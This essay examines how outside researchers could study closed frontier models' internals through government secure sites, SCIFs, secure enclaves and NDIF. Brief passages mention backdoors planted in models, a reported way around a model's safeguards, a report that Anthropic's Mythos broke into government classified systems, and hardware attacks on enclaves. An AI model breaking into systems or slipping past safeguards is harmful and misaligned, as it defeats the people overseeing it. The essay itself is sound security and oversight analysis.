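Nevo provides much of the reasoning in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo helped create RAND's scale of security levels, and thinks that no site today can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the operations that SL5 covers. In Nevo's view, nobody is likely to build such a site without US government support, because companies would bear only a fraction of the harm if somebody stole or sabotaged a model. For example, a foreign intelligence service might plant a backdoor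 for use in a future war, which would not hurt the company's profits in peacetime. A company would also put itself at a disadvantage if it spent heavily on security while its rivals did not.

Nevo wants the government to start with small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. This would suit most outside researchers, who want to study a model that already exists. Full-scale sites would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does its national laboratories.

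This is a better argument for spending public money on security than for giving the government the weights. Nevo says companies could use the same security tools themselves. The proposal also aims to protect models rather than open them to outsiders, and Nevo would admit only vetted people needed to run the site. Government systems are not safe by default either. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, relaying what the head of the National Security Agency had said, stated in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours.

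### Working in a SCIF

A sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, is a room or building that the US government has approved for handling certain intelligence secrets. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish suggested in the Alignment Forum post "Take SCIFs" that outside auditors could examine frontier models in SCIFs.

An auditor would hand over her phone and other belongings at the door. The room blocks sound and electromagnetic signals, armed guards protect it, and staff regularly search it for hidden devices. She could work with the weights as she liked, but she could not carry paper or flash drives in or out. The post does not explain how she would get her results out.

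The facility secures the weights by limiting what leaves the room, not which experiments the auditor can run. If she could copy the weights only by typing them out, at ten characters a second and one byte per character, a 2-terabyte model would take her more than 6,000 years.

Volkov and colleagues also suggest a milder version, in which researchers use laptops with no working ports and almost no software except a connection to the company's research system. The company could watch for unusual activity and lock a laptop remotely. This would be much more convenient than travelling to a SCIF. But a researcher at home could film the screen, which would copy data far faster than typing it out.

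Two leaks prompted the proposal. In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral leaked, reportedly through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with. LLaMA, which Meta had planned to release gradually to researchers and partners, appeared on the message board 4chan a week after its announcement. Although neither leak came from an audit, both show the danger of sending out copies and so support bringing researchers to the weights.

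A developer or neutral host could take the same precautions as a government facility, so the need for a secure room doesn't show that the government should own it. Volkov and colleagues want SCIFs at universities and in cities with many AI companies, and suggest sharing existing ones or putting up temporary ones. A guarded room also does little against foreign hackers if the computers inside it have an outside connection. Nevo recommends networks with no outside connection for the most flexible kinds of access to highly sensitive material, which would presumably include white-box research.

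### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

The main precedent is OpenAI's installation of o3 on the Venado supercomputer. OpenAI announced the plan, a joint effort with Microsoft, in January 2025 and released o3 to the public that April. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos in May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights.

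Scientists first used o3 for many kinds of research. Los Alamos National Laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, as planned from the start. Vox dates the move to August 2025, while the laboratory said on 28 August only that it had happened earlier that year. Work on the machine now includes studying how plutonium ages and developing safeguards against biological threats. Staff at the three nuclear weapons laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly they came to depend on it.

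The episode answers one practical doubt about deposits, because a leading developer found a safe way to put the weights of a nearly new model on a machine it did not run. Venado also has far more hardware than a trillion-parameter model needs, with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each of which includes a GPU.

But neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has mentioned outsiders studying o3's internals or publishing what they find. For the nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances. It did not say who would do the review or whether it could veto a use.

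Los Alamos National Laboratory does have some interest in testing models. It worked with OpenAI to assess whether advanced models could help someone create a biological weapon. Its later factsheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a request for sustained investment, lists evaluating AI's reliability, safety and security as one aim. Neither project would require admitting visitors.

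OpenAI keeps more control under a newer agreement, reached in early 2026, to deploy models in the Pentagon's classified network. According to Altman's description of the terms, quoted in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026), OpenAI provides the models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps employees with clearances involved. It also says it will not supply versions without safety training. A closed model can therefore serve a classified network while its developer keeps control, so the Pentagon agreement is a weaker precedent for a deposit than Los Alamos.

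### Who could get in

US security clearances are normally open only to US citizens, and the background checks can take months. Many people well qualified to study a frontier model would be ineligible, including most staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, unless the two governments made a special arrangement for them.

The government can also exclude foreigners from a model that it has not classified. In June 2026, it used an export-control directive to cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export-control powers on a particular frontier model, and it covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Safety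 researchers would look for such methods, so a facility that admitted foreigners could easily attract a similar order.

Space would also be scarce. A facility with ten desks could host 40 projects a year if a typical project occupied one desk for three months. Volkov and colleagues do not know whether working in a SCIF would slow researchers down by 20 per cent, a factor of two or a factor of ten. A factor of two would cut the total to 20 projects a year, and a factor of ten would cut it to four. Remote access of the kind Bau proposed would avoid this problem.

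### Review before publication

Someone would have to check whatever a researcher wanted to take out of the room. People who work with classified information normally submit their papers for review before publishing them. Even the Los Alamos press release about o3 has an LA-UR number, which the laboratory gives to documents it has approved for public release.

Reviewers could legitimately worry that a paper on a model's internals might explain how to remove its safeguards or reveal a trade secret. However, the agency reviewing the paper might also be using the model, and could want to hide a finding that was embarrassing or exposed a weakness in its own systems. METR can at least dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, but a researcher whose finding becomes classified might not be able to say what it was about, because disclosing it could be a crime.

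The government already keeps some of its work on AI safety secret. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give agencies early access to certain models for up to 30 days. Agencies will use a classified process to decide which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to qualify, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Outsiders will struggle to check those decisions. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that in August the White House was also working with AI companies on secret safety measures.

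An agency could make review more tolerable by setting a deadline and publishing a short list of grounds for removing material. It could also keep the research machine off classified networks. If researchers used Venado, reviewers would have to check the results for nuclear secrets as well as for sensitive information about the model. A separate machine that held only the model would leave much less to check.

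### Tighter rules for more sensitive models

Supporters of a government facility can reply that only some models need a SCIF. Researchers might study retired models remotely and recent ones through locked-down laptops. They would have to visit a SCIF only for models with especially dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software.

The Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories, seems the likeliest agency to run such a system. "It has labs, it has computers," Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI told Scientific American about the department's plan to use AI in research. The department's laboratories also work at several levels of secrecy already:

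- Argonne's service offers open-weight models to scientists at several national laboratories, who log in with the credentials of their own institutions, according to Jamison (2026), in *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community*.
- Sandia National Laboratories (2025) introduced a chat tool in May 2024 that lets its employees ask sensitive but unclassified questions.
- Venado runs o3 on a classified network.

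When Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to the classified network, several open research projects lost access to it. Vox reports that this was a big reason for ordering two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less classified science. The new machines, Mission and Vision, will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories.

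These arrangements depend on how secret the users' work is, but a deposit would need rules based on how dangerous each model is. The classified process for choosing models under the June order might help, although it covers only cyberattacks. An agency could relax the rules for a model once open-weight models had caught up with it.

Tiers would reduce demand for SCIF desks and let more academics take part. They would help least with the models safety researchers most want to understand, because the newest and most capable models would have the strictest rules. A foreign academic would probably still be unable to study Mythos 5.

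### The government's own copy

The most serious objection is that the government would acquire a working copy of the model, which the agency could run for intelligence services or the military as well as for researchers.

The Pentagon sought an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to documents from a freedom-of-information lawsuit reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). A white-box research facility would be a good place to make such a tool, because researchers there would fine-tune models to revive suppressed abilities. An agency could then keep the resulting version for its own use.

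A developer that already supplies a model to the government risks less by depositing that model's weights in a government facility. Los Alamos has had o3 since 2025, so letting researchers study that copy would not give the government a new model. But OpenAI chose to provide o3 for national security work, and a standing deposit arrangement could cover models that a developer would refuse to supply for that purpose.

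Relations between a developer and the government can also break down. The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The case was still unresolved in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A company in that position would have good reason not to give its weights to another part of the same government.

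A contract could restrict how the government uses its copy. Altman says that OpenAI's Pentagon agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But OpenAI argues that these limits are more enforceable because the model runs only in the cloud, the company's safety software stays on and its staff remain involved. By that reasoning, a contract would be harder to enforce in a deposit for white-box research, because the model would run on the government's machine and researchers would sometimes need to turn the safety software off. The government might also have legal powers that override the contract.

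Another answer is to encrypt the weights so that decrypting them takes two keys, one held by the agency and one by the developer. The agency could not start the model alone, and the developer could end the arrangement by withholding its key. This would protect a copy in storage but not one in use, because an administrator could read the decrypted weights from memory. The developer could supply its key only for scheduled sessions and send staff to watch, but this would make the research even slower and let the developer see what the researchers were doing.

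## The case for a host that cannot read the weights

Supporters of secure enclaves want the processor to stop the host's administrators from reading the weights in memory. The developer would send the weights only after checking which software would handle them. If this worked perfectly, it would matter much less who owned the machine. A university would not have to convince OpenAI that all its system administrators were honest, and an agency could not secretly copy a model for its own use.

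The researcher would gain some privacy too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect the evaluator's secrets especially badly. An enclave can hold her test questions alongside the weights without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to her.

Developers have their own reasons to want the technology. Anthropic has published design principles, written with the security company Irregular, for running models in enclaves to protect customers' data, the model or both.

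### How an enclave works

An enclave's security starts when its chip is made. According to Trask and colleagues, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer then publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the certificate to check that a signature came from a genuine chip, but the check is reliable only if the secret numbers never leak.

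When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key for it and uses that key to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in main memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. Neither the host's operating system nor its hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, ever has the key. A large model also needs GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems in which an Intel processor and several Nvidia GPUs form one protected zone and encrypt the traffic between them.

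Before sending the weights, the developer asks for an attestation. As the enclave's software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next layer. A hash is a short number that would be different if anyone had altered the software. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number the developer has just supplied, so the host cannot pass off an old report as a new one. The developer sends the weights only if every hash matches the one it expects, and it sends them over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

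A matching hash proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the program accepts remote logins, for example, an administrator can still get in and change things. An enclave needs a modified operating system, with logins, keyboard and screen disabled and outgoing messages tightly restricted. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) adds that attestation cannot rule out flaws or backdoors in the enclave system itself. Trask and colleagues want all the software above the chip maker's code to be public and reproducible, so that anyone who compiles it gets the same program and hash.

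Even with an enclave, a deposit needs a program that sends results to researchers, so the host would also need to limit how much data can leave.

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for running code on other people's confidential data, rehearsed this procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-2, a small model with public weights, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's confidential questions, so the enclave held no real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the code.

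In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) concluded, partly from this trial, that AI companies could no longer use privacy, security or intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That conclusion was premature because, as they acknowledged, the largest models would need significant engineering work, and no developer had yet entrusted a valuable model to the system.

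Google piloted double-blind evaluations in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran in an enclave with a single H100 on Google's cloud. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot in August, alongside a technical report by Trask and colleagues. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested the model on prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

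According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. Each side had to approve the other's code before it ran. Either could hide parts of its code, as long as those parts called only approved functions, none of which could send data out of the enclave.

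Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method shows only aggregate results going to the evaluator, but in AVERI's test, its staff decrypted and graded the model's individual outputs. The report does not include the model's score. Its figure for how much encryption slows computing, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the people who have to negotiate legal agreements and review code.

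The pilot showed that two organisations could use an enclave to protect real secrets from each other. It is weaker evidence for a deposit, because Google's weights never left Google's cloud. AVERI had to trust Google's machines with its questions, but the pilot did not test an arrangement in which Google has to trust somebody else's machines with its weights, as it would in a deposit.

AVERI also had to trust Google more than the design intends, and knowingly accepted this. Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not reproduce the exact build of the operating system, although its source code is public. Google found it too difficult to rewrite all of Gemini's software using open-source components, so some of the code could not be inspected.

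Larger models also need more hardware. The pilot needed one H100, whereas the weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill the memory of 25. Trask and colleagues say the next step is to run large clusters of encrypted machines.

### Studying the internals inside an enclave

The evaluators in the Gemini pilot saw only what the model wrote. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes an architecture for looking inside the model. It is meant to reveal things that black-box tests cannot reliably detect, such as abilities that training has suppressed but not removed. It has three parts:

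- enclave hardware, which protects the weights while the model runs;
- an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, a standard way for the evaluator to obtain signals from inside the model without receiving the parameters;
- a controlled exit for results, which limits how much anyone could extract.

The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, each distributing trust differently among the participants, intended to give more developers an option they can accept. The 2024 trial's design would already let the developer, the evaluator or an outside cloud company host the enclave. A deposit with a neutral host would require the developer to accept an outside machine, which is likely to be the hardest arrangement to agree on.

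According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested. The paper recommends a pilot facility.

A trial of a similar design suggests that at least part of such an interface is practical. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, wanted evaluators to be able to record and alter activations and compute gradients without receiving the weights. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the think tank ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs. It copied out activations with an interpretability library from the UK's AI Security Institute. Encryption added about 33% to the running time, compared with 6.7% when the same model ran normally.

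Most of this overhead comes from communication between the processor and the GPUs. Normally the GPUs replay a recorded sequence of instructions for each word, so they need few new ones. The library cannot read activations during a replay, so it makes the processor send every instruction separately, over a link that the enclave must encrypt.

However, the interpretability library slows the experiments more than encryption does. In tests on another model, a standard run outside the enclave took 0.445 seconds. Using the library raised this to 1.567 seconds, and moving the run into the enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds. A host without an enclave would therefore still see most of the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could avoid some of it. They work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, so an independent measurement would be useful.

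| | 2024 trial | 2026 Gemini pilot | Pour Demain's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GLM-5.1 |
| Were the weights secret? | No | Yes | No |
| Did evaluators study the internals? | No | No | Yes |
| Hardware | H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud | One H100 on Google's cloud | Eight H200s on Tinfoil's service |

None of these tests let outsiders study the internals of a model whose weights were secret. Pour Demain's list of functions also leaves out fine-tuning, so evaluators could not fine-tune a model to revive suppressed abilities.

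### Approving every experiment

Joint approval of the code suits a fixed test, but interpretability researchers usually look at one result, change a few lines and try again. If each change took 28 minutes to approve, as in the 2024 trial, a thousand experiments would need 467 hours of meetings.

*INTCC* (2026) proposes splitting the work between two environments. The researcher would write and revise her program in an ordinary environment, while a separate one, covered by attestation, would hold the sensitive material and do the calculations. Software would track which results depended on secrets and release them only through functions the parties had approved in advance. This resembles NDIF's arrangement but also protects the sensitive material from the host.

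Approving a set of functions once would save a lot of time, but it would limit researchers to experiments that someone had anticipated. It would also weaken the developer's veto. An enclave can keep a researcher's data from the developer and still let the developer decide what she studies. Beers and Toner note that OpenMined's early deployments let the model's owner reject any research question, and they suggest legislation to make owners accept important research. In the 2024 trial, Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code.

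### Trusting the chip makers

Trask and colleagues say an enclave's guarantees should hold unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break them. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". The developer still has to trust the processor's maker, usually Intel or AMD, and Nvidia for the GPU. Some of the lowest-level code is closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild it to check it.

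Many developers might accept this. They already run their models on these companies' chips, and Trask and colleagues point out that the closed code is the same for every customer, so a host cannot install a special version to attack one developer. Chip makers have also published more of their code. The security firm CENSUS tested the type of Google machine that the Gemini pilot used and found that the basic attestation and isolation worked as intended, but that the source code for important firmware was unavailable.

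Several companies now sell services built on enclaves, and some offer to take custody of a developer's weights. OPAQUE's manifest, from September 2026, is one such scheme. So far, the claim that these products are secure comes from their vendors.

### When the host can open the machine

A host physically controls its machines, and the chip makers' guarantees exclude physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed that somebody with physical access to a server could extract secrets from the enclaves of current Intel and AMD processors. They told SecurityWeek that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which depends on those processors. The 2024 trial used an AMD processor and the Gemini pilot used an Intel one.

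Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges the research but keeps such attacks out of scope. AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025), which found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but these are likely to be expensive.

These findings contradict the claim in Trask and colleagues' 2026 report that a cloud provider could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. A forged attestation could do even more damage, because the developer might mistake an unprotected machine for an enclave and send its weights there.

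AMD has issued fixes for at least one other physical attack that it also considered out of scope. But its exclusions extend to some attacks that need no physical access. AMD's *SNPeek* says that certain leaks a hostile hypervisor can observe are known and out of scope, and points to protective features in newer processors. The host controls the hypervisor, so this exclusion also matters for a deposit.

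The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, concludes that enclaves are not secure enough against a host administrator who makes targeted, active attacks. It advises people who face that threat to avoid shared machines run by providers they cannot trust, and to use enclaves as extra protection on dedicated hardware. The ICML paper may be right that the technology is ready for normal use, but preventing a host from reading the weights would require enclaves that can withstand these attacks.

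An enclave would still make theft harder. An administrator could no longer copy the weights just by logging in, and would need specialist skills and perhaps time alone with the server. The host could put the machine in a locked cage, film it and forbid anyone to open it alone. The developer could inspect it before sending the weights. These precautions depend on people, but on fewer of them than an ordinary deposit does. A standing research service would keep the weights loaded for months, so the precautions would also have to work for much longer than in the Gemini pilot, where the enclave existed only for the test.

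*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warned that existing enclaves might not withstand determined attackers and that new chips might be necessary. Until such chips exist, a developer would take less risk by depositing a retired model in an enclave than by depositing its newest one.

The developer and the host would also have to decide who could restart the model. When an enclave shuts down, its memory key is lost, and someone has to supply the weights again or unlock an encrypted copy. If only the developer can do this, it can end the deposit by refusing to help after a shutdown. An independent trustee could instead hold the key to a stored copy, with instructions to release the key only to an enclave that passes attestation. Research could then continue even if the developer went out of business, but the developer would have to trust the trustee.

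## What the National Deep Inference Fabric would need to host closed models

NDIF comes closer than any other possible neutral host to having the necessary software. According to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*, researchers have published more than 110 papers using the service or its programming library, NNsight. But NDIF hosts only open-weight models, and parts of its design depend on the weights being open.

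### From a program to a result

NNsight extends PyTorch, a framework that academic AI researchers commonly use. The researcher first loads a description of the model that contains no weights. She then writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block. Here is a rearranged version of an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, which uses a Llama model with eight billion parameters:

```
model = LanguageModel("meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B")   # description only

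with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):      # run this on NDIF
    # at the end of the prompt, set three neurons in layer 16 to 10
    model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, [394, 5490, 8929]] = 10
    scores = model.output.save()                        # send this back
```

A neuron here is one of the numbers a layer computes as an intermediate step. Setting these three neurons to a high value makes the model produce the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth".

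NNsight records the researcher's steps as an intervention graph, a map of operations and the values that pass between them. The model can be drawn as the same kind of graph, with values *V* and operations *A*, while the experiment has its own values *V′* and operations *A′*. A "getter" connects a value in *V* to an operation in *A′*, so the experiment can read from the model. A "setter" connects a value in *V′* to an operation in *A*, so the experiment can change the model's calculation. In the example, the researcher needs a setter to change the neurons and a getter to save the scores.

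The combined graph cannot contain a loop. The researcher cannot use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10. She would have to save the value and use it in a second run.

NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. NDIF splits the largest models across many GPUs, each holding a slice of the weights. Every GPU receives and runs the whole graph. One machine then gathers the results, and the researcher's computer downloads them. If her code inside the block picks the highest-scoring word, the download could be a single number.

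Many researchers can use the same loaded model because each graph changes only its own run. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic that lets researchers run any code on a model. They consider it unsafe for Garçon users to share a model, so each user needs a separate copy, which would be very expensive for a model with a trillion parameters.

### Who pays for NDIF and what it runs

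In 2024 the NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University to build the service. By August 2025 it had committed about $6.2 million of that, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, which reproduces the federal award record. The award runs until the end of April 2028. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), at the University of Illinois, provides the computers, and a consortium of 63 universities and colleges helps train users.

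NDIF runs on part of NCSA's Delta supercomputer. It uses one server with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and six servers with four older A40s each. The H200s have 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total.

In mid-2026 NDIF listed the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as "warm". Presumably NDIF keeps the hot models in memory and loads the warm ones on request. The H200 server could not hold both warm models at once, because their weights together take up nearly 1,500 gigabytes.

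### Argonne's service shows only the answers

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) launched its own inference service in 2025. Scientists send requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, one at a time or in large batches. A gateway checks each user's identity and passes the requests to Sophia, a cluster of Nvidia A100 GPUs, or Metis, a machine with SambaNova chips. In the early months, dozens of users ran millions of requests.

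ALCF offers the service as a more stable alternative to commercial models, but describes no way to read activations, compute gradients or alter a layer. Hosting a closed model on this system would therefore let researchers study little more than they already can through the developer's API, although the developer would no longer see their queries.

Argonne is not unusual among public institutions in running large models for many users. Jetstream, another public research service, offered four open-weight models through a chat page and an API in October 2026, according to its *Inference Service Overview*. Access to a model's internals, which NDIF provides, is much rarer.

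### A grant for open models

NSF's award is for experiments on "the largest-scale open AI systems". This wording does not expressly exclude closed models, but Northeastern would be wise to get NSF's agreement before spending the award on protecting a company's secrets. Northeastern would also need funding beyond April 2028. A developer could pay, but that would undermine the host's neutrality.

The grant may not be the main obstacle. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* (2024) said researchers would not get ChatGPT or Gemini because the companies had not opened them to outside research. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues have since encouraged commercial providers to adopt their approach in their own products. NDIF's code is public, so OpenAI could offer NNsight access from its own servers without depositing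 its weights.

### Layer names and shapes

The code above works only because the researcher knows that layer 16 contains a component called "down_proj" and that this component receives at least 8,930 numbers (NNsight counts from zero). She learns this from the model's description, which names every component and gives the shape of every block of weights. She could also use the shapes to calculate the exact number of parameters. The names might also reveal how the developer arranged the model's attention, or whether it used a mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the model run for each word.

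Meta has already published all of this for Llama. Anthropic does not share details of its architecture even with METR's embedded evaluators, so it is unlikely to put them in a file that every NDIF user downloads.

A host could hide some of the architecture by letting researchers read and change the output of each layer, under a neutral name, but nothing inside the layer. Researchers could still count the layers and see how many numbers each one produced per token (the width). For a conventional model, these two figures are enough to estimate the size roughly. A common rule of thumb puts the number of parameters at 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so the rule gives 406 billion. The rule doesn't work for a mixture of experts.

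This restriction would also rule out the experiment above, which changes neurons inside a layer. Alternatively, the developer could show the full description to approved researchers who had signed a confidentiality agreement. These researchers would need permission to name the components in their papers, or other scientists would struggle to repeat their work. Developers might find this arrangement easier to accept for a retired model, provided its successors had a different design.

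### Code written for other chips and frameworks

NNsight works with models written in PyTorch, but a developer's code may use another framework or rely on chips the host does not have. Google, for instance, builds Gemini with a framework called JAX and mostly runs it on chips it designed.

The chips may be an easier problem than the software. Google ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an Nvidia H100 for its 2026 pilot, and OpenAI's o3 runs on Nvidia hardware at Los Alamos, but neither case shows that NNsight could attach to the developer's code. Engineers wrote that code to produce answers quickly and had no reason to make every intermediate value available. Arjun Guha, one of NDIF's leaders, told Northeastern University that experiments on a model's internals require running it very differently from a normal commercial service.

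The developer could rewrite the model in PyTorch, but it would have to check that the new version behaved the same way. Or it could write an adapter that let NNsight attach to the existing code. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) suggests that adapters are practical. In December 2025 NDIF rebuilt NNsight's support for vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, and made it work with models spread over several GPUs. But vLLM is open source, so NDIF's engineers could read all its code. For a secret program, the developer's engineers would have to write most of the adapter themselves or let the host's engineers see the code.

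### Vetting and separating users

Anyone can register for a free key to use NDIF, and *Get Started* describes all of NDIF's models as open for public use. According to *The Fabric*, NDIF's NSF-funded computers are reserved for education and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. These rules are reasonable for models that anyone can download. For a closed model, the host would also have to check each researcher's employer, ties to competitors and confidentiality agreements.

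The host itself would have to enforce decisions about who may use a closed model. In the system Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues present, a model's provider controls access through Hugging Face, where users download the model's description. Having that file would not reliably show that a researcher has permission to use a closed model, because another researcher could have passed it on. The host's server would need its own list of approved users for each model.

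NDIF's protections are meant to stop one user's experiment from changing the model for everyone else, not to keep the weights secret. NDIF gives users a copy of the parameters to work with, and NNsight lets them read those parameters, which is harmless when they are already public. A host of closed models would have to block that access, or allow only calculations on the weights that return a small result. It would still need egress limits in case researchers found another way to get the weights out.

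Evaluators who share a model should also be unable to see each other's prompts or results. Giving each a separate copy would make this easier but would multiply the hardware needed. The software has also changed since Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described it, with 59 code changes in one January 2026 release, so a developer would need to test the current version instead of relying on the paper.

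Other users of the supercomputer pose a further problem. Delta serves many unrelated projects and, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*, shares two file systems with a sister machine, DeltaAI. A closed model would need separate storage, or at least encryption with a key that the rest of the cluster could not access.

### How many GPUs a deposit would need

A trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes at half precision. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 15 GPUs. The table gives the same calculation for other models and for DeltaAI's GPUs, which have 96 gigabytes each.

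| Model | Size of weights | H200s needed | DeltaAI GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, one byte per parameter | 671 GB | 5 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, two bytes | 810 GB | 6 | 9 |
| One trillion parameters, one byte | 1,000 GB | 8 | 11 |
| One trillion parameters, two bytes | 2,000 GB | 15 | 21 |
| Two trillion parameters, two bytes | 4,000 GB | 29 | 42 |

These are minimums, because the GPUs also need memory for activations. Computing gradients takes more memory, since the GPUs have to keep each layer's activations until the backward pass reaches that layer. Long prompts and simultaneous users add to the total.

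In practice, a host would use whole servers. Two servers with eight H200s each would provide 2,256 gigabytes, leaving 256 gigabytes of working memory for a 2-terabyte model. NDIF uses only one such server. NCSA lists eight for its Delta machine, so the deposit would occupy a quarter of them for as long as it stayed loaded. DeltaAI has 152 servers with four GPUs each, and six of those would be enough. The public machines have room for a deposit, but NCSA would have to take that capacity from other scientists.

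NDIF's existing H200 server could only just hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, leaving 128 gigabytes free, but NDIF would have to unload its largest open models first. If the developer normally ran the model at two bytes per parameter, compressing it to one byte could slightly change the activations researchers wanted to study.

### Free experiments or signed code

NDIF's speed and flexibility conflict with the strictest proposals for protecting weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) places interpretability research inside a Weight Enclave, the isolated zone that holds the weights. The draft bans interactive coding there and requires every program to pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs.

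An NDIF user can change one line and rerun the experiment within seconds. If each revision took one working day to test and sign, an experiment that needed 50 revisions would take ten weeks.

A host might argue that an intervention graph is a file that NDIF's server reads, like a prompt, rather than a program. NNsight builds each graph from a fixed set of 217 basic PyTorch operations. Reviewers could test and sign the server once, then let researchers send any graphs they liked.

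This might satisfy the rule's wording, but probably not its purpose. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone extracts data by combining operations that are each permitted. They say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. But NDIF is useful because it lets researchers combine operations in ways nobody has planned.

One proposed solution is to allow only fused kernels, which perform several steps as a single operation, after verifying that no combination of them can leak data. This would make research harder because researchers could no longer read the values computed between those steps.

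Researchers could instead develop a method on an open-weight model and submit only the finished program for testing. NDIF already encourages them to write code on a small model and then run it on a large one. This approach would work well for repeating an earlier experiment or comparing two models, but badly for investigating a surprising result. Bau's hope that outsiders would discover dangers nobody had thought of depends on that kind of investigation.

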